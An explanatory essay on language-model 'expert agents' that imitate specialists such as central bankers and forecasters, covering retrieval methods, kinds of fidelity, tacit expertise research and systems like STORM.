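# Expert agents built from retrieved background knowledge and how faithfully they imitate real specialists

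## What is an expert agent, and what would make it faithful?

An expert agent is a language model set up to act as a human specialist, such as an economist, a judge or a security analyst. It may play a type of specialist or a particular named person with a public record. The builder sets up the agent mostly with text, which tells the model what role to play and often adds material from the field or from that person's own writing. The agent is faithful to the extent that its answers match those of the specialists it represents, though an answer can match in one respect and differ in another.

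A language model is a program that has learned how texts continue from a very large body of writing. It answers a question piece by piece, predicting at each step which words are likely to come next. The prompt is all the text the model is given to work from, including the question and any standing instructions or documents. A role description is the part of the prompt that describes who the model should act as, and it can run from one line to a full biography. The persona is the character the model then presents.

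Retrieval is a search that happens before the model answers. Software compares the question with a stored collection of texts, finds the passages closest in meaning, and copies them into the prompt. The model itself does not change. The base model is the model before anyone adds a role or any material. A grounded agent is an agent whose answers draw on retrieved or compiled sources.

### One question, four set-ups

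Suppose the question is whether the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, should raise interest rates this month. Higher rates tend to slow inflation but usually also reduce growth and jobs, so competent people can look at the same figures and disagree. In October 2026 the Fed left its rate unchanged while two of its policymakers, Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, pressed for a quarter-point rise, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026).

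The plain base model will probably answer the question with a tidy review of the considerations on each side, and a recommendation if the user insists on one. Its training also stopped at some date, so unless the prompt contains this month's inflation figure or the model can search the web, its answer will be based on economic conditions that may have changed.

Adding the line "You are an experienced monetary economist" to a prompt will likely make the answer's vocabulary more technical and its tone firmer. But the line contains no facts about the economy or about any economist, so any expertise in the answer was already in the base model.

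In the third set-up, the agent keeps its role and can also search a library of economic research. The prompt might now include two passages on how long a rate rise takes to affect prices. The answer can cite findings that were missing from the base model's training data or that the model reproduces badly, and a reader can check them. But the answer still doesn't represent any particular economist's views, and because economists' papers disagree, it depends a good deal on which passages the search retrieves.

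The fourth set-up replaces the library with one named economist's speeches. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, did this for seventeen of the nineteen members of the Fed's rate-setting committee. They extracted 24,333 short statements of position from speeches, testimony, press conferences and meeting transcripts. Each agent had its member's biography as a role description, and for each question the software retrieved up to five of that member's own statements. To make the agents respond to events, they also began every question with a short briefing on current inflation, unemployment and the Fed's rate. Without the briefing, the agents' average stance stopped tracking the Fed's moves, even though the agents still had the biographies and the statements, which convey a member's leanings but not current economic conditions.

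### Why people build them

Specialists are scarce, busy and expensive to consult. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), who simulate the chief financial officers of public companies in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, note that surveys of executives reach a limited number of firms, are run only periodically and take time to compile. *Simulating the SPF* (2025), a talk about imitating the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American poll of economic forecasters, adds that the questions in such surveys are hard to change. Fang, Bazilinskyy and Martens (2026) point out in *Interviewing Silicon Experts* that researchers tend to recruit interviewees through people they know, which produces panels whose members are too alike, and that tired interviewees give shorter and less considered answers.

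Fang and colleagues used agents to prepare for interviews of this kind. They set up seven agents, including a safety regulator, an accident investigator and a product manager, and asked each what a driver must know to use an automated car safely. The answers yielded 58 distinct items for human specialists to assess later. The researchers think human specialists are still necessary because the agents lack tacit knowledge (what practitioners know but cannot state) and bear no responsibility for a dangerous design.

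Helm and Dassori's agents feed an index that its builders update as new statements appear. The index is meant to anticipate what the Fed will do, so it only makes sense if the agents resemble the actual people on the committee. The driving list, by contrast, can be useful even if no real regulator would have drawn it up, since people check it before anyone relies on it.

### Whom the agent stands for

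The agents in the driving study each imitate a type of specialist, as do those in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025). That paper represents the Fed's committee with agents that are either hawkish (readier to raise rates) or dovish (slower to raise them). No single person's answer could prove such an agent wrong. A fair check of a hawkish agent would compare its answer with those of several real hawks to see whether it falls among them. The obvious danger is that the agent is a caricature who wants to raise rates whatever the data show.

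A named individual is a more demanding target, because the agent can be wrong about what that person said or did. Graham and colleagues took 6,075 answers that financial officers gave between 2002 and 2025 to a survey run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve. For each answer, they had a model play the officer of that company at that date and rate the American economy's prospects from 0 to 100, then compared its rating with the executive's.

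An agent needs more than general competence to pass a test like that. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI systems that do office and professional work, observes that two analysts can draw different conclusions from the same records because they start from different assumptions or accept different trade-offs. Both may be doing good work, but an agent that stands for one of them has to reach that analyst's conclusion. Xu and colleagues would test this on held-out cases, where the analyst has made a decision using comparable information and the agent has not seen that decision.

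The target can also be a whole population. Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, gathered the characteristics of the survey's participants by hand and built a synthetic forecaster from each. Because the survey publishes its answers anonymously, nobody can match an agent's forecasts to those of the person it is based on. Researchers can still compare the two groups' averages and how widely their members differ. In such a comparison, individual agents can be wrong about individual people without doing harm, as long as the errors cancel. For the same reason, a good match between the groups does not justify using one agent as a stand-in for one forecaster.

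### Four kinds of likeness

Kassis (2026), in *MIMEO*, imagines a small AI laboratory that wants an agent to choose its next research direction. The agent has a file compiled from the public work of the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The file might help the agent quote Sutton, make its answer recognisably Sutton-like, or change which direction it recommends, and any of these could happen without the others. These effects correspond to three senses of fidelity, and a fourth applies to groups of agents.

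Fidelity in knowledge means that the agent knows the facts and findings that the specialist knows, including the documented positions of the specialist if it imitates a named person. Strictly, it also shouldn't know anything the specialist doesn't. Fidelity in manner means that its answers match the specialist's in vocabulary, emphasis, length and way of hedging. Fidelity in judgement means that it makes the choice the specialist would make on the same information. Fidelity in spread applies to groups, and means that the agents differ from one another about as much as the specialists do.

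An invented committee member, Anna Holm, shows how these can differ. In her speeches, Holm has warned about inflation for twenty years, in a dry tone and with a fondness for stories about the 1970s. But she has voted to hold every time unemployment had risen for three months in a row. Unemployment has now risen for three months, inflation is 3.4%, and she votes to hold.

An agent with access to Holm's speeches cites the right passages, tells the right story about 1974, sounds so much like her that her staff could not tell the difference, and recommends a rise. Its knowledge and manner are good, but its judgement is wrong because her speeches never mentioned the habit that settled her vote. Another agent, given only the line "you are a central banker", writes bland prose, has none of Holm's history and recommends a hold, which matches her decision. With only three options (raise, hold or cut),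 one match is weak evidence that the agent will match her next decision.

Suppose Holm is one of nine committee members, six of whom vote to hold and three to raise, and each member has an agent. If all nine agents recommend a hold, they match the committee's decision and the votes of six members, but they show no disagreement. Suppose instead that three agents recommend a rise, and that the members they imitate voted to hold. The agents now split six to three, exactly as the committee did, but this panel is worse at imitating individual members because only three agents agree with their own member.

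Real simulations can have the same problem. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which studies simulated shoppers, not specialists, distinguishes similarity of style from "decision fidelity". Decision fidelity requires simulated and real customers to be equally likely to move to each next stage of deciding after the same conversation so far. A stricter version requires this separately for customers who ended up buying and those who did not. Otherwise, a simulator can make buyers too hesitant and non-buyers too keen, and still look realistic on average.

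A question cannot test an agent's judgement if every specialist gives the same answer. *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that all 93 economists in a Reuters poll at the start of December 2026 expected the Fed to raise its rate by a quarter point the following week. An agent that predicts the rise agrees with all of them, so its answer cannot show which of them it resembles. A better test is whether the agent expects at least one more rise to follow, which only 52 of the 93 did. Neither answer shows what an economist thinks the Fed should do, since an economist may well predict a rise and think it a mistake.

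Graham and colleagues measured spread by dividing the standard deviation of the agents' ratings in each quarter by that of the executives' ratings, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal disagreement. The ratio averaged 0.26 for executives answering the survey for the first time, when the agent had a company profile but no earlier answers from that person. The description of the job therefore produced only about a quarter of the disagreement found among the executives. When the prompt included the person's earlier answers, the ratio averaged 0.90.

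### A better forecaster can be a worse imitation

Accuracy measures how often, or how closely, an agent's answers match the truth. Fidelity measures how closely they match the specialist's answers, right or wrong. Suppose an economist forecasts inflation of 3.0%, an agent imitating that economist forecasts 2.5%, and actual inflation is 2.4%. The agent's forecast is more accurate, with an error of 0.1 percentage points compared with the economist's 0.6, but it differs from the economist's forecast by 0.5 points.

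Better engineering could not close that last gap without making the agent less accurate. The distance between two forecasts is always at least as large as the difference between the sizes of their errors, so an agent far more accurate than a person cannot also closely match that person's forecasts. Even equally accurate forecasts can differ. A forecast of 1.8% is off by the same 0.6 points as the economist's, but is 1.2 points away from it.

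Graham and colleagues explicitly target the expectation that the executive stated, even if it was biased, because executives' expectations are associated with what their companies go on to do. Xu and colleagues conclude that a faithful prediction can reproduce the person's mistake.

Agents often err by outperforming the people they imitate. Hansen and colleagues' synthetic forecasters were frequently more accurate than the human ones, particularly at medium and long horizons. This accuracy is useful for forecasting but is a defect when the goal is to learn what forecasters think. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a similar distortion in agents that imitate members of the public. These agents tended to display perfect knowledge where the real people had gaps, and they more often picked answers associated with higher cognitive ability.

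A panel of agents can match specialists' accuracy and still imitate them poorly if its members disagree much less than the specialists do. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave a model 2,368 different descriptions of economists and had it answer fifty rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. For current-year inflation in the rounds up to 2023, the agents' median forecast was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and the human panel's by 0.19. The model's training text covers most of those years, so memory may have helped, though errors stayed broadly comparable in the six later rounds. Removing the descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy. But the standard deviation among the agents was typically only 0.03 points, compared with 0.16 among the human forecasters. A central bank that wanted only the median forecast would therefore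 have lost little by using the agents, but they would have misled a bank that uses disagreement among forecasters to judge how uncertain the outlook is.

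## What do real specialists have that a description or a library lacks?

The text that sets up an expert agent can contain only the expertise that someone has put into words. Psychologists and sociologists studied how much of a specialist's expertise this covers long before language models existed. They found that specialists rely on a good deal of knowledge that they have never written down and often can't state when asked.

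Specialists have what the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His example was a familiar face, which most people can pick out among a thousand others but can't say how. The right kind of questioning can draw out some tacit knowledge. Polanyi noted that police showed witnesses a collection of noses, mouths and other features, and the witnesses could choose the right ones even though they couldn't have described them.

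*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes how many scientists tried to build an early type of carbon dioxide laser from circuit diagrams. They naturally stood the capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful team copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This worked because it kept the connecting wire short, but a builder could copy it without knowing why. The explanation, that a long wire has too much inductance and so resists sudden changes in current, became widely understood and entered the written record only later. A library compiled in the early days would have included the circuit diagram but not this way of mounting the capacitor. The sociologist Harry Collins, who began his career studying laser builders,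 told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on pieces of information.

### What a specialist sees in a problem

Specialists also get more out of the same words. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted the problems by how similar their solutions would be, without pencil and paper, so nobody could solve them first.

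Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but they sorted the problems very differently. The undergraduates sorted by the objects in the problem, putting blocks on inclined planes in one pile and rotating things in another. The doctoral students grouped problems that depended on the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even if the problems didn't look alike. They also took longer on the first sort, 45 seconds a problem against the undergraduates' 30, perhaps because they had to work out which law applied.

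Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems that varied the objects and the governing physical law independently. Two of them described the same situation and differed only in the final question. A beginner sorted the 20 problems entirely by objects, while a physics professor's sorting matched the researchers' classification by law on all but one.

In another exercise, eight graduate students and eight beginners circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The graduate students' words were almost always a subset of the beginners', so they weren't finding clues the beginners had missed. The two groups differed in what they inferred. When two physicists explained their choice of method, they cited features such as a "before and after situation", which the problems never mentioned. One of the physicists had a first idea of the relevant law after reading, on average, about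 a fifth of the text.

The contrast between experts and novices is less clean than textbook summaries suggest. Most of the "experts" in the original work were still students, and parts of it compared only two experts with two novices. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that surface similarities misled experts too, and that some novices could reason from principles. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with whole classes and got contrasting results. The basic finding still matters for anyone who gives an agent a library, because a search by topic can fail the way a novice does, returning passages about inclined planes when the problem is about energy.

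### Recognising a situation

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire crew commanders, expecting to learn how they compared options under time pressure. The commanders mostly said they hadn't compared any. They recognised a familiar kind of situation, which gave them a sense of what to watch for, what would happen next and what usually works. If they doubted an action, they imagined it playing out and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Similarly, Chi and colleagues cite chess research that attributes strong players' memory for positions to a large store of familiar patterns.

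Klein's best-known case is a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. He felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, moments before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known existed. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. When questioned, he recalled that the living room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire, that the fire had been oddly quiet, and that the water had had no effect.

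That questioning became the critical decision method. The interviewer asks for one real incident in which the person's experience made a difference, and lets them tell it without interruption. The two then build a timeline and mark the points where the person's understanding changed or where they could have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what the person saw, heard and expected, and which earlier cases came to mind. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what a less experienced colleague would have missed. Interviewers avoid asking for general rules, because people tend to answer with what the textbook says.

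*An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* describes how researchers interviewed expert nurses in neonatal intensive care. The nurses could often tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before tests confirmed it. Some of the signs they described were missing from the training literature of the time, so a search of that literature could not have found them.

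### How much specialists leave out

A few medical studies have measured what experts leave out when they teach. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared three experts' filmed lessons on cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway, with a list of 46 steps drawn from interviews with three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 71% of the clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, the same experts described 44% of the steps unprompted and only 66% even after the interviewer probed.

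This evidence comes from one operation and three teachers, and a teacher may reasonably skip what students can see for themselves. But the list of steps also came from what surgeons said in interviews, so it leaves out anything that none of them could put into words. The true gap could therefore be larger.

Some of the missing knowledge is useful once someone has written it down. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six trauma surgeons about the same operation and built a course from their answers. They randomly assigned 26 trainees to this course or the usual one. Surgeons who didn't know which course each trainee had taken then used a checklist to score them as they operated on a model. Trainees from the new course averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the others averaged 15.14,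 although the two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge. The checklist came from the same interviews as the course, which probably inflated the new course's scores. Even so, an agent could read the slides, script and printed aid that the trainees worked from.

### Talking like a physicist

A person can also understand a field well without being able to do its work. Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans call the ability to do the work contributory expertise, and fluency in the field's language interactional expertise. Their review *Expertise revisited I* (2016) traces the idea of interactional expertise partly to Collins's long immersion among physicists who study gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in spacetime. Collins could discuss the subject with them over lunch but could not do a calculation or help build the apparatus. Interactional expertise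 is valuable in its own right. According to *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006), peer review and specialist journalism both depend on it.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of this fluency. In the earlier one, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field answered them. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which was which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

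By 2015 Collins had been attending far fewer meetings. He repeated the test with eight new questions and more people answering. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32, giving their fellow specialists an average of 27 and Collins 25. Physicists from other fields in the same department scored 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work scored 17. When two ordinary social scientists marked the same answers, every group scored between 17 and 20. Any test of an expert agent has the same weakness if its judges lack the specialism, because all the answers look equally expert to them.

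Collins lost marks on a question about why a future detector should go underground. He gave a reason that had been correct ten years earlier, and at first he believed the physicists were wrong. Specialists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more than moving air. He could fill a gap like that with a short conversation, but his sense of whom to take seriously was harder to recover. When news of a possible detection arrived in September 2015, he saved emails from 45 people in the first two days. He roughly knew 20 of them, and he often couldn't tell how much weight to give the others' remarks.

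These tests had one subject, Collins, who was unusually committed and also wrote them up. They show that a person can acquire a specialist's way of answering through conversation alone. They provide little evidence about contributory expertise, since nobody asked him to analyse data or build anything.

### What this means for a model that learns from text

A language model also learns from words without doing the work. Collins (2024) partly accepts this parallel in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, writing that in some senses "language contains practice" and that today's models come much closer to human socialisation than the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s did. But he objects that people often mistake the internet for the sum of human knowledge. Researchers learn much of what they know by talking face to face in small groups, where newcomers also learn which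 sources to ignore.

Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard type of detector. One praised its text, equations and figures, but the physicists decided not to study it. Collins and Thorne say the reasons included never having heard of the author or the journal, and subtle matters of style. They argue that most of these judgements come from spoken conversation, which models aren't exposed to.

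*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the library is bad. The researchers gave a GPT-5.1 chatbot ten fringe papers on gravitational waves, and gave another chatbot ten on the fine structure constant, a basic number in atomic physics. They told both chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Physicists scored the chatbots' answers at around 0 to 2 out of ten, compared with 6 to 10 for the ordinary model. The answers were so fluent that the non-physicists on the team could not have spotted the errors unaided. The experiment shows that a model will follow bad sources when instructed to, but not whether it would have rejected them without that instruction.

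The role description given to an agent is mostly a label, and even a full biography of a surgeon leaves out the cases that made the surgeon experienced. Retrieved papers supply published findings and arguments, but they rarely include the near misses, the abandoned attempts or the colleague whose results nobody trusts. An agent imitating a named person gets what that person chose to say in public, which, as Kassis points out, is less than what decades of practice taught them.

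Retrieval itself does not impose this limit. A builder could store interviews about past cases as easily as papers, if somebody conducted them. Kassis proposes collecting such interviews, with the expert's consent, and having an agent observe the expert at work for months. Kassis's own tests used only public material, so they left open whether interviews and observations would change an agent's decisions. A record of someone's actions can also reveal things they never said. Anna Holm, the invented central banker, did not mention her voting habit in her speeches, but anyone could find it by comparing her votes with the unemployment figures.

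The same reasoning supports the main reply to Collins. The base model was trained on far more text than any builder will add, including case reports, accident inquiries, court rulings and arguments between practitioners. It may have learned patterns in specialists' decisions that no specialist ever stated. The title of one paper, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), makes a similar claim. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" physicists' reasons for ignoring fringe work from physicists' writing alone. They doubt that physicists would accept such statistics as a substitute for judgement, since every radical idea is rare at first. That objection assumes a model can only treat rare ideas as irrelevant, but the written record also contains specialists' arguments about which odd ideas deserved consideration.

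Part of the disagreement is over what "tacit knowledge" means. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that the researcher Budding thinks language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which concerns whether a system's internal workings have the right structure. Collins and Thorne ask whether a model has the knowledge of a particular closed group. A model could have tacit knowledge of English grammar in Davies's sense and still be unable to tell which laboratory's results the physicists discount.

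The reply works best for old and well-documented practice. It is much weaker where neither the behaviour nor the reason for it left a written trace, or where specialists learned something recently and have only talked about it. Better reasoning would help a model infer more from the evidence it has, but could not supply a conversation that nobody recorded. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model in a research community to learn from its conversations, as Collins did over 45 years, but they think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. Collins never had one either, and his answers to seven written questions did not reveal this.

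## How are expert agents built from retrieved material?

Even specialists who leave a lot unsaid have usually published more than a builder would want to include in every prompt. Helm and Dassori's collection, for example, has 285 documents for the Fed chair alone. Much of the work in building a grounded agent therefore goes into selecting a few relevant passages to give the base model for each question.

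### From a pile of texts to an answer

The builder first chooses whom to imitate, and the written record limits the choice. Helm and Dassori had to leave out two Fed policymakers, one who had no published record and one whose only outlet blocked automated access. A builder who wants to imitate a type of person has to decide whose texts are typical. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Grounded Empathy*, combined three interviews with social media posts and video transcripts to build an agent that plays a restaurant server. The server is not a specialist, but the method is the same. Lin, Wang and colleagues warn that such an agent tends to represent an average person, which can hide unusual or contradictory experiences.

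The next step is to collect the texts and record who said what, and when. This is difficult because interviews and transcripts have several speakers, and specialists often describe a view in order to reject it. Helm and Dassori kept only the member's own turns and told the model that processed them to ignore positions attributed to other people. The relevant date is when a text became public. Fed transcripts come out about five years after the meeting, so an agent tested on a past decision could otherwise use statements that no outsider had seen at the time.

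Software then cuts the texts into passages. A short passage can lose the condition attached to a claim, while a long one may cover several subjects and match none of them well. Lin and colleagues used passages of 200 to 300 Chinese characters. Helm and Dassori allowed up to 6,000 characters, then had a model reduce each passage to one-sentence statements of the member's position, each stored with a verbatim quotation. The statements are easy to search, but because the model wrote them, they preserve what a member thinks better than how the member talks.

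An index makes the passages searchable. When a question arrives, the software scores the passages against it and keeps the best matches. Lin and colleagues tried different numbers of passages and settled on 20, which gave enough context without too much irrelevant material.

The role description comes next. For the restaurant server, it specifies a name (Xiaomei), an age (22), a job, a warm and colloquial tone, and rules such as answering in the first person and combining the retrieved passages instead of repeating them.

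Finally, the software puts the role description, the passages and the question into one prompt, and the base model writes the answer. Lin and colleagues also include the last 25 turns of the conversation to keep the agent coherent. The base model isn't forced to draw its answer from the passages. If they don't cover the question, it can fill the gap from its training, in the same voice, and a reader may not notice unless the agent cites its sources.

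### Finding the right passage

Keyword search usually ranks passages with a scoring rule called BM25, which raises a passage's score for each word it shares with the question. Rare words count more than common ones, because "inflation" narrows the search far more than "the". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages are scored somewhat lower because they contain more words that could match by chance.

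Embedding search compares meanings. A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and it learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software does the same to the question, then measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

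Suppose someone asks the agent imitating Anna Holm, the invented central banker, "Will higher wages push up inflation?" In this example, the question's vector is (2, 2, 0), and the three numbers stand roughly for prices, pay and office management. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more (768 for the restaurant server), and no single number has an obvious meaning.

| Passage | Words shared with the question | Vector | Cosine |
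|---|---|---|---|
| A. "When pay grows faster than output, shops charge more." | None | (2, 1, 0) | 0.95 |
| B. "Higher wages for our own staff will push up the bank's costs." | Higher, wages, will, push, up | (0, 2, 2) | 0.50 |
| C. "In 1974 the price of bread rose three times in a month." | None | (2, 0, 0) | 0.71 |

For passage A, the numerator is 2×2 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 6. The lengths are √8 and √5, and their product is about 6.32, so the score is 6 / 6.32 = 0.95. An agent that retrieves two passages would get A and C, which is a reasonable result. Keyword search would rank B first, although B is about the bank's payroll, and would give A a score of zero.

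Keyword search does better when the exact words matter, as with the name of a law or a half-remembered phrase. Embedding search can also miss the difference between a claim and its denial, which matters a lot for imitation. A passage in which Holm denied that wages drive inflation would probably score nearly as high as A, because both are about the same topic. If she changed her mind in 2015, the search may return both views without showing which one she still holds. A builder can combine the two kinds of search, but Kassis lists a proper comparison of keyword, embedding and combined search for expert profiles as future work.

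### STORM, an early design

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, a system that researches a topic through simulated interviews. GPT-3.5 asked and answered the questions, and GPT-4 wrote the finished articles. Shao and colleagues noticed that a model asked directly for questions about a topic mostly produced basic ones about what, when and where. They expected a model with a particular point of view to ask better ones. For instance, an event planner researching the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics might ask about transport and the budget.

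STORM draws its perspectives from Wikipedia. The model lists topics related to the new one, and the software fetches the tables of contents of their articles. The model uses these to propose up to five perspectives, each with a short description of what an editor with that perspective would focus on. The system adds one more perspective, that of a writer who covers the basic facts.

Each perspective goes to a simulated Wikipedia writer, who interviews a simulated topic expert for up to five rounds. The writer asks one question at a time and can follow up on earlier answers. The model playing the expert turns each question into search queries, and a filter based on Wikipedia's rules on reliable sources removes untrustworthy results. The model then writes a reply from the remaining results and is instructed to support every sentence with them.

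After the interviews, the model drafts an outline from memory and revises it using the conversations. For each section of the article, it retrieves the collected sources that best match the section's headings and uses them to write the text. It then removes repetition and adds a summary at the top.

The writers have the distinctive roles, but they only ask questions. A topic expert gives all the answers. It has no field, career or opinions, and its role description is little more than an instruction to use the gathered information well. Its expertise is whatever the search returned, plus anything the base model adds.

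Shao and colleagues tested STORM's articles on 100 topics whose Wikipedia pages were created or heavily edited after the models' training ended. They kept the real page out of the search results and measured how much of its content STORM recovered. Ten experienced Wikipedia editors also compared STORM's articles on 20 topics with those of a simpler system that searched the web and wrote from an outline. Two editors judged each pair, preferring STORM in 26 of 40 judgements. They rated its organisation at 4.00 out of 7, against 3.25 for the simpler system, but found its claims no easier to verify.

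The perspectives improved the outlines only slightly. With GPT-3.5 writing the outlines, the full system scored 86% on a measure of how well they covered the human article's headings. It scored 84% without perspectives and 78% without the back-and-forth of conversation. The perspectives had a larger effect on the search, raising the number of different sources found per topic from 54 to about 100.

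The editors' complaints apply to any agent that answers from retrieved text. Seven of the ten said the articles sounded emotional or lacked neutrality, a tone that came largely from the web pages. A model used to check the citations classified about 15% of the sentences as unsupported by the cited passages. The most common error was an unjustified connection. For example, one article called religion the most important aspect of life in the town of Lahaina, but cited a source about Hawaii that never mentioned Lahaina.

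The aim was not to imitate real specialists, and none of these tests measured how closely the agents resembled them. For example, no real event planner assessed whether the simulated one had asked the right questions.

*Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor, Co-STORM, which moved the roles from the agents that ask questions to those that answer them. A user can watch the discussion and join in. A model reads background on the topic and proposes a list of experts. For AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of molecules, it suggested an AI expert, a geneticist and a molecular biologist. Each expert searches the web before answering. Discussions among experts alone tended to become repetitive and narrow, so a simulated moderator asks questions based on sources that nobody has used yet. With one expert instead of a panel, the final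 report's depth score stayed at 3.77 out of 5, while removing the moderator lowered it to 3.41. The moderator's questions seem to have mattered much more than the variety of experts.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls STORM a direct academic precursor of commercial "deep research" products, which search the web repeatedly and write a cited report. *ViDR* (2026) traces the same development through open-source systems to products from OpenAI and Google. The older design is still useful, for instance in *DataSTORM* (2026), which runs Co-STORM to get a broad view of a topic before its agents explore a database.

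But STORM has fallen behind as a way of doing research. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) had systems write the related-work sections of academic papers and combined seven measures into a score between 0 and 1. STORM scored 0.073, while a plain search agent using the same base model scored 0.135. OpenAI's product, with a stronger model, scored 0.309. The task didn't suit STORM, which was designed for encyclopaedia articles. STORM beat the plain agent on how many of its claims its sources supported, but the simulated interviews gave it no overall advantage here.

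### What the model sees when it answers

Expert agents differ most in what their prompts contain when they answer. The contents of the prompt also determine how a builder can update the agent.

| Design | What the base model sees | How to update it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval for each question | A role description and the best-matching passages | Add texts to the collection |
| Compiled profile | The same summary of the person every time | Compile it again |
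| Hand-written role with a common briefing | Its own role and the background given to every agent | Write a new briefing |
| Invented or banked role | A description of a person who may not exist, sometimes with retrieved texts | Write or draw another description |
| Further training | The question, and perhaps a short role description | Train the model again |

Builders can combine these designs. Helm and Dassori's agents have a biography, retrieved statements and a shared economic briefing, and they can have the faults of each design.

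With fresh retrieval, the typical error is crediting a passage to the wrong person. The search ranks passages by topic, so it can rank an opponent's words highly when the specialist quotes them in a speech, and the prompt then gives the model little indication that the words are someone else's. Builders can prevent this by labelling the texts carefully when they collect them. The agent also receives only fragments, so if an economist set out an argument in one chapter and its exceptions in another, the search may find only the argument.

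A compiled profile avoids some of this because a model reads the whole collection in advance and writes a summary. Kassis's tool, MIMEO, draws on about 25 sources per person and produces a file of roughly 2,000 words for the agent to load every time. MIMEO ranks ideas by how many sources repeat them, which favours whatever a person says often, and two copies of the same talk can count twice. The tool checks quotations against the stored text, but one genuine quotation still appeared under the wrong source.

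Profiles more typically fail by going out of date. Kassis warns that a profile can keep presenting views its subject has dropped, or state as a general rule something the person said only about certain cases. Fresh retrieval can return old views too, but the passages can carry dates, which a summary easily loses. An agent that opens a profile only when it seems relevant may also not open it at all. When Kassis tested this arrangement, the agent opened the file in 5 of 16 runs, so the profile could not have affected the answer in the other 11.

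Panels, including some versions of the Delphi method, often give agents hand-written roles and a common briefing. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulates the Fed's rate-setting committee with agents that read economic indicators and the Beige Book, the Fed's summary of regional business conditions published before each meeting. The agents debate the options and vote. The system's best version correctly predicted the committee's decision at 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%). That score doesn't cover members' individual votes.

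Because every agent in such a group reads the same briefing, any disagreement has to come from the role descriptions or from chance. A role can also contradict the briefing. If an agent's role is to worry about high inflation but the briefing shows inflation below target, the agent can ignore the figures or drop the role. A real hawk might instead argue that the figures are temporarily low, but a one-line role doesn't give the agent that argument. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision*, the agents also see each other's decisions and revise their own, which may pull them further from their starting roles.

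Some builders let a model make up the roles. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) had a model invent each research agent's expertise and working habits, such as whether it prefers to explore or to collaborate. The agents then analysed cancer data and searched a shared archive of one another's papers. Liu and colleagues wanted varied agents that wouldn't all settle on similar ideas, so it didn't matter much whether the agents resembled real researchers.

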